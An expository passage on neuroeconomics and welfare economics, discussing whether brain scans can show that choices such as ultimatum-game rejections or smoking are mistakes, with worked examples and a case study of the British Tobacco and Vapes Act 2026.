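Brain scans can help explain a choice without showing that it is an error, a point researchers sometimes overlook in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Dean describes a 2003 study in which Alan Sanfey and his colleagues scanned people as they received offers. The anterior insula was more active for unfair offers than for fair ones, and rejection was more likely when activity there was stronger. Gul and Pesendorfer quote a newspaper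 interview in which one of the researchers said that rejecting a small offer makes no economic sense. But utility theory does not require people to want only money. Someone who rejects every offer below $3 because they would rather punish a mean player than take the money can have consistent preferences.

Context effects are harder to judge. In the earlier example of normalization, adding a third option made people choose worse options more often. These extra choices are errors if judged by the options' values. But Steverson and colleagues proved that they can also result from a limited brain making the best possible trade-off between accuracy and effort.

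Neural data could help separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. Suppose that a perfect chooser would earn 10 points on average, the best code for the available neurons and spikes would earn 9.7, and the person earns 9.6. Then 0.3 of the lost 0.4 points is due to the brain's limits, and the other 0.1 is avoidable. Choices alone do not reveal the noise and capacity that determine the 9.7, but neural recordings could provide estimates of them. Kurtz-David and colleagues found that people adapt to their environment without reaching efficiency, which suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. It remains a matter of judgement whether to call a choice irrational because it falls short of 10 or only if it falls short of 9.7.

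Neural evidence can more directly show whether a choice is a mistake when a model separates what people want from how they perceive the options. Suppose someone prefers a sure $10 to a 58% chance of $19, which is worth $11.02 on average. If their utility function is concave, they are getting what they want. If they value every dollar equally but underestimate how much larger $19 is than $10, they are giving up about a dollar on average by their own standard. Evidence that they encode numbers imprecisely would support the second explanation, as would their switching to the gamble after seeing its average value.

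### Neural data and judgments of welfare

In standard economics, people are better off with x than with y if they would choose x over y. Gul and Pesendorfer say that this is a definition of welfare, not a theory. Evidence cannot disprove a definition, although economists may replace it with another. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that neuroeconomics offers no replacement. Gruber and Kőszegi, however, argue that once people's preferences change over time, economists can no longer assume that those people act in their own best interests. On this view, a government may have reason to tax cigarettes even if smoking harms only the smoker.

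Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, separates the question of how people decide from the question of what is good for them. Econometricians say that data identify something if enough of the data would determine it. Choice data therefore cannot identify which of two models is correct if both imply the same probability for every sequence of choices. Zhu shows that neural data can distinguish such models, but only if they imply different neural signals for the same choices.

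The result also depends on the assumed link between prediction error and brain signal. Suppose one model predicts errors of 2, 1 and 3 on three occasions and another predicts 4, 1 and 5. A researcher who assumes only that the signal rises with the error cannot separate them, because both models rank the occasions in the same order. Assuming a linear link would separate them, because the gaps between the errors have different proportions. A model that predicted 1, 2 and 3 would rank the occasions differently, so the researcher could distinguish it from the other two even under the weaker assumption. The proof requires that the researcher fix the possible links in advance, compare the models in the same environment and measure the signal quickly enough. It does not show that real scanners are precise enough to detect the difference.

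No such result is available for welfare. In Zhu's model, a person acts on a weighted average of a long-run and a short-run utility. Suppose a cigarette has a long-run utility of −2 and a short-run utility of 4, and not smoking has a utility of 0 on both. When the smoker is calm, the long-run utility has a weight of 0.8, so a cigarette is worth −0.8 and they do not smoke. The sight of an ashtray lowers the weight to 0.4, so a cigarette is worth 1.6 and they light one. A policy that removes ashtrays leaves the smoker 2 units better off by the long-run standard and 4 units worse off by the short-run standard.

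Perfect data on choices and brain activity could reveal both utilities and both weights, but not which utility measures the smoker's welfare, because the choice of welfare standard has no effect on the smoker's behavior or brain activity. The researcher has to argue for a standard on other grounds, for instance that smokers endorse their long-run goals when they reflect calmly. Zhu extends the point to AI systems trained on human feedback, whose reward signals do not by themselves measure what is good for the user.

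Zhu uses the British Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts sales by date of birth, as a practical test. The government's assessment valued health gains at £70,000 per year of life in full health and used no neural measurements. In a 2023 policy paper, the government had said that more than 80% of smokers started before the age of 20 and that addiction had taken away their choices. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a rival theory in 1988, in which people weigh the future costs of an addictive habit before taking it up, and their choice is not a mistake. According to Zhu, both accounts can produce the same pattern of young people taking up smoking, the same response to price rises announced in advance and the same stated wish to stop.

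The accounts imply different prediction errors, so brain data could in principle separate them. Existing scans cannot, because they mostly record how smokers react to pictures of cigarettes, not how young people decide whether to buy them. Better scans might strengthen the case that the law prevents mistakes. For some policies they would add nothing, because economists can already measure the relevant bias from behaviour, as they do when calculating a corrective tax. No scan could show that £70,000 is the right value for a year of healthy life, or that it is fair for two adults born a few days apart to have different rights to buy tobacco.
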